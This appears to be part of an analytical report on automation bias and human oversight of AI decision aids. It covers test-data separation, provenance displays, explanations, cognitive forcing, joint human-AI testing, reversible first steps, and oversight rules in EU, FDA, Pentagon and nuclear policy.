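Running tests on a separate machine is the obvious way to keep simulated attacks off live displays, but NORAD had no such machine in 1979. Congress's auditors predicted that its later test centre would prevent a repeat, but they had not measured its effect.

Even when tests run on separate machines, the system needs a way to tell test data from real data in case the two mix. Labeling the data "test" is the weaker method, because the data pass as real if the label is lost or someone sets a switch wrongly, as happened at the Australian ground station in March 1980. Designers can instead have real sensors sign each message with a secret code that test equipment does not have. If a signature is lost, the system then rejects a real message instead of accepting a false one. In a missile warning system, this replaces the risk of a false alarm with the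 risk of missing an attack, so the system should alert staff whenever it rejects a message.

Some tests still have to run on the live system. The faulty multiplexer of June 1980 was part of NORAD's live system, and tests on a different machine would not have found it. A test alarm for a control room's alarm monitor also has to pass through the equipment that operators rely on. Test messages sent through live equipment should be harmless even if someone mistakes them for real ones, as NORAD's line-check message was after its 1980 redesign.

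### Age, provenance and uncertainty on the screen

A record can have several dates, and a screen that shows only the latest one can mislead. Suppose a target entry for a building is based on a photograph from 2013. An analyst last reviewed the entry in 2019, and a program copied it into a new format this morning. The label "Updated today" would be true, but an officer using the entry needs the date of the photograph, because that is when somebody last had evidence of what the building was. When software combines several items into one conclusion, it should show the age of the oldest item the conclusion depends on.

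Provenance displays should also distinguish what a sensor measured from what a program or person inferred. In 1980, duty officers could see sensor readings beside NORAD's computed totals, whereas the "F-14" tag on the Vincennes did not show that it came from one momentary reading. These cases suggest that provenance displays are worthwhile, but they are not trials, and the two command centres differed in other ways.

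Warnings that a record is old don't prevent errors if people override them, as senior commanders reportedly did before the strike on Minab. A stricter design would block an old record from the strike list until someone attached a recent image. This would take hours of analysts' time, and commanders in a hurry would want a way to bypass it.

Uncertainty is harder to display than age. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* recommends labels such as "low", "medium" and "high" confidence, because people often struggle to use percentages. The labels need published definitions, or one officer may read "medium" as 30% and another as 70%. A meal-planning experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) offers little support for using percentages. Participants who saw the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain, along with an explanation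 of its advice, did no better than those who saw only the explanation.

A confidence figure comes from the same calculation as the answer, so it can be wrong for the same reason. In 1983, the Oko system rated a false missile warning as highly reliable because the sunlight that triggered it had passed all the system's checks. The research team at Ohio State University that tested nurses with wrong predictions wants machines to show how their output differs from the real situation, even when they cannot detect the difference. Showing the raw measurements beside the conclusion partly does this, because people can then spot a mistake that the software has missed.

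### Explanations help when they are easy to check

Many designers hope explanations will let people spot bad advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested when this works in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted its route, which passed through a wall whenever the suggested exit was wrong.

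In small and medium mazes, highlighting the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people accepted fewer wrong exits when they could see the route. Checking the route in a small maze takes about as much effort as solving the maze, but in the largest, checking whether the route breaks through a wall is much quicker than searching for the exit.

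The form of the explanation mattered too. When the researchers replaced the highlighted line with written directions ("left, left, up, right"), people followed wrong advice as often as they did with no explanation. In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. But only 15 people tried that version, and a program that could detect its own mistakes well enough to mark them could avoid making them. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

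These explanations had an unusual advantage because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. A chatbot's explanation of why a ship's cargo is suspicious can read well and still be false, and an analyst may have to redo the work to check it, as with the written directions. The notes in the Ohio State experiment also made little difference, and some studies have found that explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice.

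Linking each claim to the exact line of the manifest or intercepted message would give the analyst a better explanation than a paragraph of reasoning. The analyst can read one line faster than they can research the cargo, and can easily notice if the cited line isn't there.

### Making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing interrupts people at the moment of decision so that they don't accept advice too quickly. Buçinca and colleagues compared three versions of it in their online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a similar-tasting replacement. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures. In one version, people made their own choice before seeing the AI's. In another, they waited 30 seconds to see it, and in the third they clicked a button to see it.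 A comparison group saw the advice and its explanation at once, and some people worked without AI. The three forcing versions did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | No advice to follow | 64% | 48% |

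Forcing reduced the harm from wrong advice but did not raise overall accuracy. People who had received no advice still did much better on the questions where the advice was wrong. Because a quarter of the advice was wrong, the figures imply that when the advice was correct, people chose correctly about 72% of the time if it was shown at once and about 67% of the time with forcing. Some participants who thought harder apparently rejected good advice as a result.

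Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the aid is wrong. In the experiment, forcing raised accuracy by about 19 percentage points when the advice was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the advice was right, so the gains and losses would cancel out if the aid were wrong about a fifth of the time. If the effects were the same with an aid that was wrong only 5% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by nearly 4 points. This estimate is rough, because the 5-point loss is within the experiment's margin of error. It also treats all mistakes as equally serious, whereas a hospital or an air-defence unit might accept many small errors to avoid one fatal one.

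The forcing versions made people more sceptical but had other drawbacks. People rated them as more complex than advice shown at once (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), and when the advice was wrong, people tended to do worst with the designs they most trusted and preferred. People who enjoy mental effort also benefited more from forcing. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their rate of fully correct answers, including the replacement, from 2% to 11%. The rate for other people rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

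Other trials have found no benefit. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested a checklist called SLOW on doctors and medical students, without any AI. After each of ten cases designed to trigger errors of judgement, the checklist prompted them to ask whether they were sure, what was missing, whether the opposite might be true and what the worst case was.

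The group using the SLOW checklist solved an average of 2.8 cases out of ten, and the control group solved 3.1. About three-quarters of the 300 people who began the trial gave too few usable answers to count, so the trial was smaller than planned. Even so, its margin of error makes a gain of more than half a case unlikely. The checklist did not measurably slow people down, and O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether some users just clicked through it. Doctors who tried the tool in separate interviews liked it and thought it improved their reasoning. Users in the meal experiment preferred designs that protected them less, and these doctors approved of a tool with no measurable benefit, so a satisfaction survey is a poor way to choose between safeguards.

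### Prompts and stated reasons for doubt

A reflection machine is a program that asks the user questions about a recommendation instead of giving another one. In medicine, it might ask which other diagnosis would fit or point out that the patient is unusual in some way. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recommends such programs together with defeaters, which are stated reasons for doubting a particular output. An undercutting defeater challenges the basis of the output, and a rebutting defeater gives evidence for a different conclusion.

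| Output | Undercutting defeater | Rebutting defeater |
|---|---|---|
| "This building belongs to a naval base" | "The image behind this entry is ten years old" | "A school lists this address on its website" |
| "This cargo is for a nuclear programme" | "A chatbot inferred this, and no source states it" | "Food-packaging plants use the same pumps" |

These examples are invented, but the facts behind the first row were all available before the Minab strike. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters for countering automation bias, which seems right where the system can find contrary evidence. But a program needs a second source to rebut a wrong entry, while it can report an image's age from the entry itself. Undercutting defeaters are therefore more practical for systems with a single database.

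The case for both tools so far rests mainly on argument. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that neither suits decisions that people must make in seconds, that too many defeaters could overload the operator, and that answering compulsory questions could become routine. They suggest that a language model could prevent this last problem by varying its questions. They also respond to the worry that people might defer to the reflection machine itself by saying that it asks questions and does not supply facts. This response is only partly convincing, because a question about one possible error draws attention away from others.

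A simpler measure is to tell people beforehand that they will have to answer for their decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Skitka and others in which this reduced both omission and commission errors, but only when participants had to account for their overall performance or their accuracy. Making them accountable for the secondary task of following a target did not help. Organisations can easily make accepting the computer's advice the safe choice for a doctor's career, for example by requiring a page of writing to reject it but only one click to accept it. Asking for the same short justification in both cases would remove that difference.

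### Practice with an aid that fails

People who use a reliable aid rarely get to practise catching its errors, but simulators can provide that practice. A crew might train with a display that freezes or that labels a friendly aircraft as a missile, then learn afterwards what evidence could have revealed the error. Skitka found that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors, in which people follow an aid's wrong advice, and this gives some support for simulator practice. But practice cannot help when people have no evidence that the computer is wrong, as with the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

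Trainees who see an aid fail in half their exercises could learn to reject its correct advice at work. In-Mind reports that people supported by a highly accurate AI often do worse than the AI would alone, because they override correct advice. In one study of lung cancer scans, experienced radiologists were right about 60% of the time and the AI 80%. Instructors can reduce the risk of unwarranted distrust by stating the aid's real failure rate and including many exercises in which it is right.

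Where a false warning could set off a real response, managers who want to plant false warnings to keep people alert should do so in a simulator. Planting them during ordinary shifts would put test data back on the live display.

### Testing people and computers together

A hospital might find in separate tests that an algorithm is right 90% of the time and its nurses are right 80% of the time. It still wouldn't know how well the nurses would do with the algorithm. If they are right 95% of the time when its advice is correct and 20% of the time when it is wrong, they will be right in 87.5% of cases overall (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20%), which is better than the nurses alone but worse than the algorithm alone. If the cases the algorithm gets wrong are no harder for the nurses than the rest, using it has reduced their accuracy on those cases from 80% to 20%.

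The Ohio State team therefore argues for testing people and algorithms together, with good, mediocre and poor output from the algorithm. The team has been developing this method, called Joint Activity Testing, since 2020, mostly in projects with 20 to 30 participants. The experiment with nursing students and nurses was much larger, and its four set-ups let the researchers separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the notes. The journal paper on the experiment, *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, reports both gains and losses with every version of the AI.

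The team wants tests to include, at a minimum, measurements of people and AI working together and a range of challenging cases. This is sound, and it costs little compared with an accident. The tests should also include mediocre output, because a plausible estimate that is somewhat wrong may be harder to catch than an absurd one. For example, random 2s on a missile display were easier to doubt than a coherent simulation of an attack.

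A hospital has to run the algorithm on many ordinary cases to learn how often it errs, as several did with Epic's sepsis model. Measuring rare human mistakes also takes many trials. If people resist wrong advice in all of 300 independent trials, the true rate at which they accept it could still be about 1%. Test participants also know they are being watched, so they may check more carefully than they would at the end of a night shift.

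### First steps that people can undo

Procedures can limit the damage from errors that get past every other check. A warning need not lead directly to the final action. It can lead first to a step that is easy to undo, and more serious steps can require stronger evidence. A simple rule gives the probability at which each step becomes worthwhile:

P > C ÷ (C + L)

Whether a step is worth taking in response to a warning depends on the probability that the event is real, the harm the step does if the warning is false, and the harm it prevents if the warning is true. Suppose that starting a bomber's engines for no reason does 1 unit of harm and losing the bomber on the ground does 10,000. Starting the engines is worthwhile once the chance of an attack exceeds about 1 in 10,000. If a mistaken step does as much harm as a correct one prevents, the chance has to exceed 50%.

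The same reasoning applies in other settings. A nurse who receives a sepsis alert can recheck the patient before anyone gives antibiotics. If each hour of delay raises mortality by 4%, a 15-minute check raises it by about 1% for patients who have sepsis. The check also spares many patients without sepsis an unnecessary drug. A navy that suspects a freighter can follow it while analysts examine the report. A pilot with a fire warning can reduce the engine to idle and look at the other indicators before shutting the engine down.

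A step is reversible only if someone has the authority and a reason to reverse it. In June 1980, bomber crews stayed on alert after NORAD had rejected the warning, and a higher-level conference automatically triggered the launch of a command plane. Each step should therefore lapse unless new evidence supports it, and no step should automatically trigger the next. Military preparations also carry a risk that the formula leaves out unless C includes it. An opponent may see bombers starting their engines and respond with its own preparations, which the first side's sensors will then detect.

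Designers and planners can sometimes create time for a first step in decisions that seem to leave none. A country whose missiles can survive an attack does not have to launch them on a warning. A Patriot crew that fears an anti-radiation missile can, in principle, switch off the radar that the missile homes in on. This would have given the crew that shot down the Tornado an alternative to firing, but the battery could not have tracked ballistic missiles while its radar was off.

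## Laws and policies on human oversight

A rule requiring only that a person make the final decision would have changed little in most of the cases so far. People approved the strike on Minab, fired on the Iranian airliner and launched the missile that hit the Tornado. They lacked a way to discover in time that their information was wrong. Some current laws and policies at least partly address this problem, while others require only that a person decide.

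### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, policing or running the electricity supply. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that people can "effectively" oversee such a system while it is in use. The company that makes it, called the provider, must supply it in a form that enables the overseer to do five things:

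- understand the system's limits and monitor it, with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance"
- "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- "disregard, override or reverse" the output
- stop the system safely.

This requires much more than a signature. The second item mentions automation bias, especially with systems that give information or recommendations to people who make decisions, so it explicitly covers systems that influence decisions indirectly.

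Knowing about automation bias may help somewhat, as Skitka's training did, but overseers still won't know which output is wrong. If a program correctly processes a ten-year-old record, even an alert overseer has no anomaly to detect. The act separately requires organisations to ensure that the input data they control are relevant and representative. This requirement might cover an outdated record, although it doesn't mention age.

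*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the hospital, not the software company, decides how many alerts a nurse handles in a shift. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an online guide, notes that Article 26(2) does make organisations that use a system responsible for their overseers' competence, training, authority and support. The list does not mention time, so unless "support" includes it, a hospital could arguably comply while giving a well-trained nurse with full authority only 30 seconds per alert.

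Article 14 of the EU AI Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, border and asylum work, where a mistake can lead to an arrest, if they consider it disproportionate. A second person helps less if both people compare the same blurred photograph with the same lookalike.

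None of this is binding yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The act also excludes AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", so it would not apply to a missile warning display or to Maven, even in a European army. Ordinary alarm software that follows fixed rules, like FirstEnergy's, probably doesn't count as AI under the act. The American power-grid standard that requires a monitor for such software is narrower but addresses the fault more directly.

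### Clinical software that a doctor can check

In the United States, whether decision-support software needs regulating depends partly on whether a doctor can check its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is based on a December 2016 law that excluded some software from the definition of a medical device.

*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, explains that software is exempt from FDA regulation as a device only if it meets all four criteria. The fourth is that the software is intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional is not meant to "rely primarily" on them, according to the statute as quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy. The FDA issued its current guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing a version it had issued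 about three weeks earlier.

According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. An article in the National Law Review adds data quality, the method's limits and patient-specific information to the list. The patient-specific information matters most for catching an individual error, because a doctor who knows only that an algorithm performed well in trials cannot tell whether it is wrong about a particular patient.

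Under the new guidance, software meant for time-critical decisions may also fail the fourth criterion, because the professional may be unable to review the basis for its advice. Few other oversight rules take this sensible approach of treating urgency as a reason not to depend on the human check. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has still not explained which decisions are time-critical. A different article in the National Law Review says that the term could cover much of health care and that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is. A sepsis alert seems an obvious example of software for time-critical decisions.

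The FDA also relaxed its rule that software must offer a list of options to be exempt from device regulation. The agency will no longer enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria for exemption. A list reminds doctors that alternatives exist, but adding poor options would not help them when only one treatment makes sense.

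The weakness in this approach is that the test covers the software's purpose and what it displays, but not how well clinicians catch its errors. The Ohio State experiment suggests that a program can let clinicians review the basis of its advice without protecting them from its mistakes. Exempt software also reaches hospitals without FDA review, so the clinician's check may be the only one. Makers could support their claim to the exemption by testing whether clinicians catch deliberately wrong output.

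### Directive 3000.09 and software that recommends targets

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The department issued it in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not require a human in the loop, as *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explained before that revision.

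The directive covers some software that only advises. A weapon that finds possible targets and points them out to its operator counts as "semi-autonomous", and its controls must be "readily understandable to trained operators". This rule would cover Patriot's classification software, which is part of a weapon. But the directive does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems", so it probably does not cover a separate program that recommends targets to a planning staff, as Maven can. Whatever software they use, people who approve targets must obey the law of war, which requires them to take feasible precautions to verify that a target is military.

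CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials still think of autonomous weapons as drones and munitions, although software now combines the sensor data and assigns the targets. It recommends defining them to include any software that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". This definition would cover software that commands a swarm of drones, but not a program whose every recommendation needs a person's approval, the arrangement under which officers approved targets in Iran.

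The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and it is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline. The memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor what it does and correct it, but does not specify what officers should be able to see about how a system reached a recommendation.

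### Nuclear decisions

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement was political, had no means of verification, and did not mention the warnings that such a decision would be based on. NORAD's false alarms of 1979 and 1980 would not have violated it. Podvig's argument that a human in the loop guaranteed very little during those alarms also applies to this statement.

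The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of US nuclear policy, made a broader commitment to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" that decision includes early warning. The Biden administration repeated the commitment in October 2024 in guidance that accompanied National Security Memorandum 25. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance", which appears to include the nuclear provision. The public text of NSPM-11 doesn't mention nuclear weapons, though a planned classified annex may.

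Congress has so far legislated mainly on how a decision to use nuclear weapons is carried out. A defence act of December 2024 states that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" when the military executes a president's nuclear orders. A bill approved by the Senate Armed Services Committee in June 2026 would go further and ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It leaves out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). As described there, neither the bill's ban nor Gillibrand's covers AI used to warn a president that an attack is under way.

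General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions while people kept the authority to make them. Faster analysis is useful if it leaves people more time to check the results, but they can also reach a wrong conclusion sooner.

A complete ban on AI in early warning would rule out software that might distinguish sunlight from missile exhaust more reliably than Oko's did. A narrower rule could require that officers always see the sensor readings beside the AI's conclusion, and that no AI conclusion count as one of the two kinds of evidence needed to confirm an attack. Officers could then use the software without mistaking its summary of the satellite data for a second source.

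### Congress after Minab

The same Senate bill, a draft of the annual defence act, contains the most detailed congressional proposal of the year on military AI. Committee members finished the bill about three months after the Minab strike. It repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds practical requirements. Systems would have to give the people controlling them adequate monitoring data, let them intervene, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

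With these records, investigators of a strike like the one on Minab could see which data had led to the target and whether those data had come with a warning. A database of near misses could include cases like the false report about the Chinese ship, which became public only through unnamed sources. The value of these measures depends largely on whether the final law treats planning software as a covered system. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to confirm that systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

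The bill had not become law by mid-November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212, but an attempt to open debate in the Senate failed. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise, and both bills would expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passed one first. The oversight provisions might survive even then, because they largely follow a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Reed is in line to chair the committee after the Democrats' victory in the November elections.

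At a hearing on 16 September, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of AI-assisted decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

A month later, the Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But the office that teaches staff about these principles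 had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and the principles come from a memo, which is weaker than a department instruction.

### What oversight rules assume about people

In its TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, lists assumptions that often underlie rules on oversight and considers many of them too optimistic. Several of these assumptions are easy to compare with events and experiments.

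| Assumption | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Pathologists abandoned correct estimates after seeing wrong ones from an AI |
| Operators have the authority to decide | In June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Command's predecessor had orders to alert the bombers on any sign of attack |
| People and machines do better together | Nurses and students did worse with the most misleading predictions than without AI |
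| Explanations improve oversight | Written directions did not help people reject wrong exits from a maze |
| Operators are able to do the task | The Patriot crew that hit the Tornado had about a minute and no view of the wider airspace |

These assumptions sometimes hold. A highlighted route helped people in the largest maze, and NORAD's officers correctly judged that their data were false. But a rule that takes the assumptions for granted gives an organisation no reason to check whether they hold for its own staff.

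TechDispatch calls oversight "meaningful" only if a person's involvement improves decisions, and "effective" only if it has a real benefit, such as preventing harm. Meeting this standard is much harder than showing that somebody approved each decision. An organisation would need to compare results with and without the human check, and might find that the check makes results worse for some tasks.

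### When approval becomes a formality

There are two arguments for requiring a human decision. The first is accountability. An officer or a doctor who has to approve an action can be questioned and, if necessary, punished under the law, and so has a reason to be careful. The second is that the requirement gives a person a last chance to notice what the designers did not foresee, as Petrov did in 1983 and as the officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship did.

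Critics reply that human approval can become a formality. A reviewer who has hundreds of recommendations to check, little time and only the computer's evidence will approve nearly all of them, and the organisation can still report that a human decided. The rule may do harm if managers use the human check to justify a weak system or to skip other tests.

Accountability can go wrong in a similar way when the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. TechDispatch cites Madeleine Elish's term for this, the "moral crumple zone". US investigators may have made this mistake when they blamed Patriot's operators for the loss of the F/A-18. Punishing an operator for an error that nobody in that position could have detected won't help the next operator detect it.

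Some rules are especially easy to satisfy without real oversight. The US Department of Homeland Security forbids its staff to rely "solely" on AI output to make arrests, conduct searches or deny benefits, but an officer who glances at the output and agrees with it has arguably not relied solely on it. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the department kept this ban when it recently revised its policy but allowed its chief AI officer to waive it, within the limits of the law.

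The objection is strongest against rules that require only that a person approve the system's output. People have caught serious errors when they had independent evidence and time to use it, so the objection doesn't show that human checks are useless. A better rule would ensure that reviewers have both and test whether their checks work.

### Records, staffing, time and authority

Records could show whether a person really reviewed each decision. The system could store what the reviewer saw, how old each item was, which independent source the reviewer consulted and how long the review took. The Pentagon already has a rule of this type for software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that treats AI-written code as "unverified input". Developers must review and test it as rigorously as other code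 and record which models they used. Under a similar rule for intelligence reports, readers would have known that a chatbot had interpreted the Chinese ship's manifest.

A high approval rate alone does not prove that reviewers are careless. If only 1 recommendation in 200 is wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them. To tell a perfect reviewer from an inattentive one, auditors can take a random sample of approved decisions and check each one again from original sources. If a share p of approved decisions is wrong, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one is

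1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 in 200 cases is wrong, a sample of 100 has about a 39% chance of including an error, and a sample of 600 about a 95% chance. Auditors who check only a few dozen cases could easily find nothing wrong with a process that fails regularly. TechDispatch recommends audits, sampling and enough time for each review.

Human oversight requires enough reviewers and time for the number of decisions. A rule could limit daily approvals based on the number of reviewers and the time a proper check takes, with exceptions only when a named commander accepts the risk in writing. Commanders would object that an enemy may not wait, but this objection is stronger for mobile missile launchers than for fixed buildings. When an incoming missile will arrive within a minute, no staffing rule can give reviewers enough time, so regulators have to test the software, its criteria and the crew's training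 beforehand.

Reviewers also need the authority to stop an action, without harm to their careers if the computer turns out to have been right. Overriding a warning should be harder than it reportedly was before the Minab strike. A rule could require anyone who overrides a warning to state the new evidence that justifies doing so.

Ben Green, who researches government algorithms, proposes shifting the burden of oversight from individual reviewers to institutions. Under his proposal, as described in the Effective Altruism Forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an agency would have to justify its use of an AI system and evaluate the system, and a democratic body would then review and approve it. Much military software is secret, so a legislature's defence committee might have to review it in place of the public. Before deployment, the committee could ask how often trained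 staff noticed wrong output when tested under realistic time pressure.
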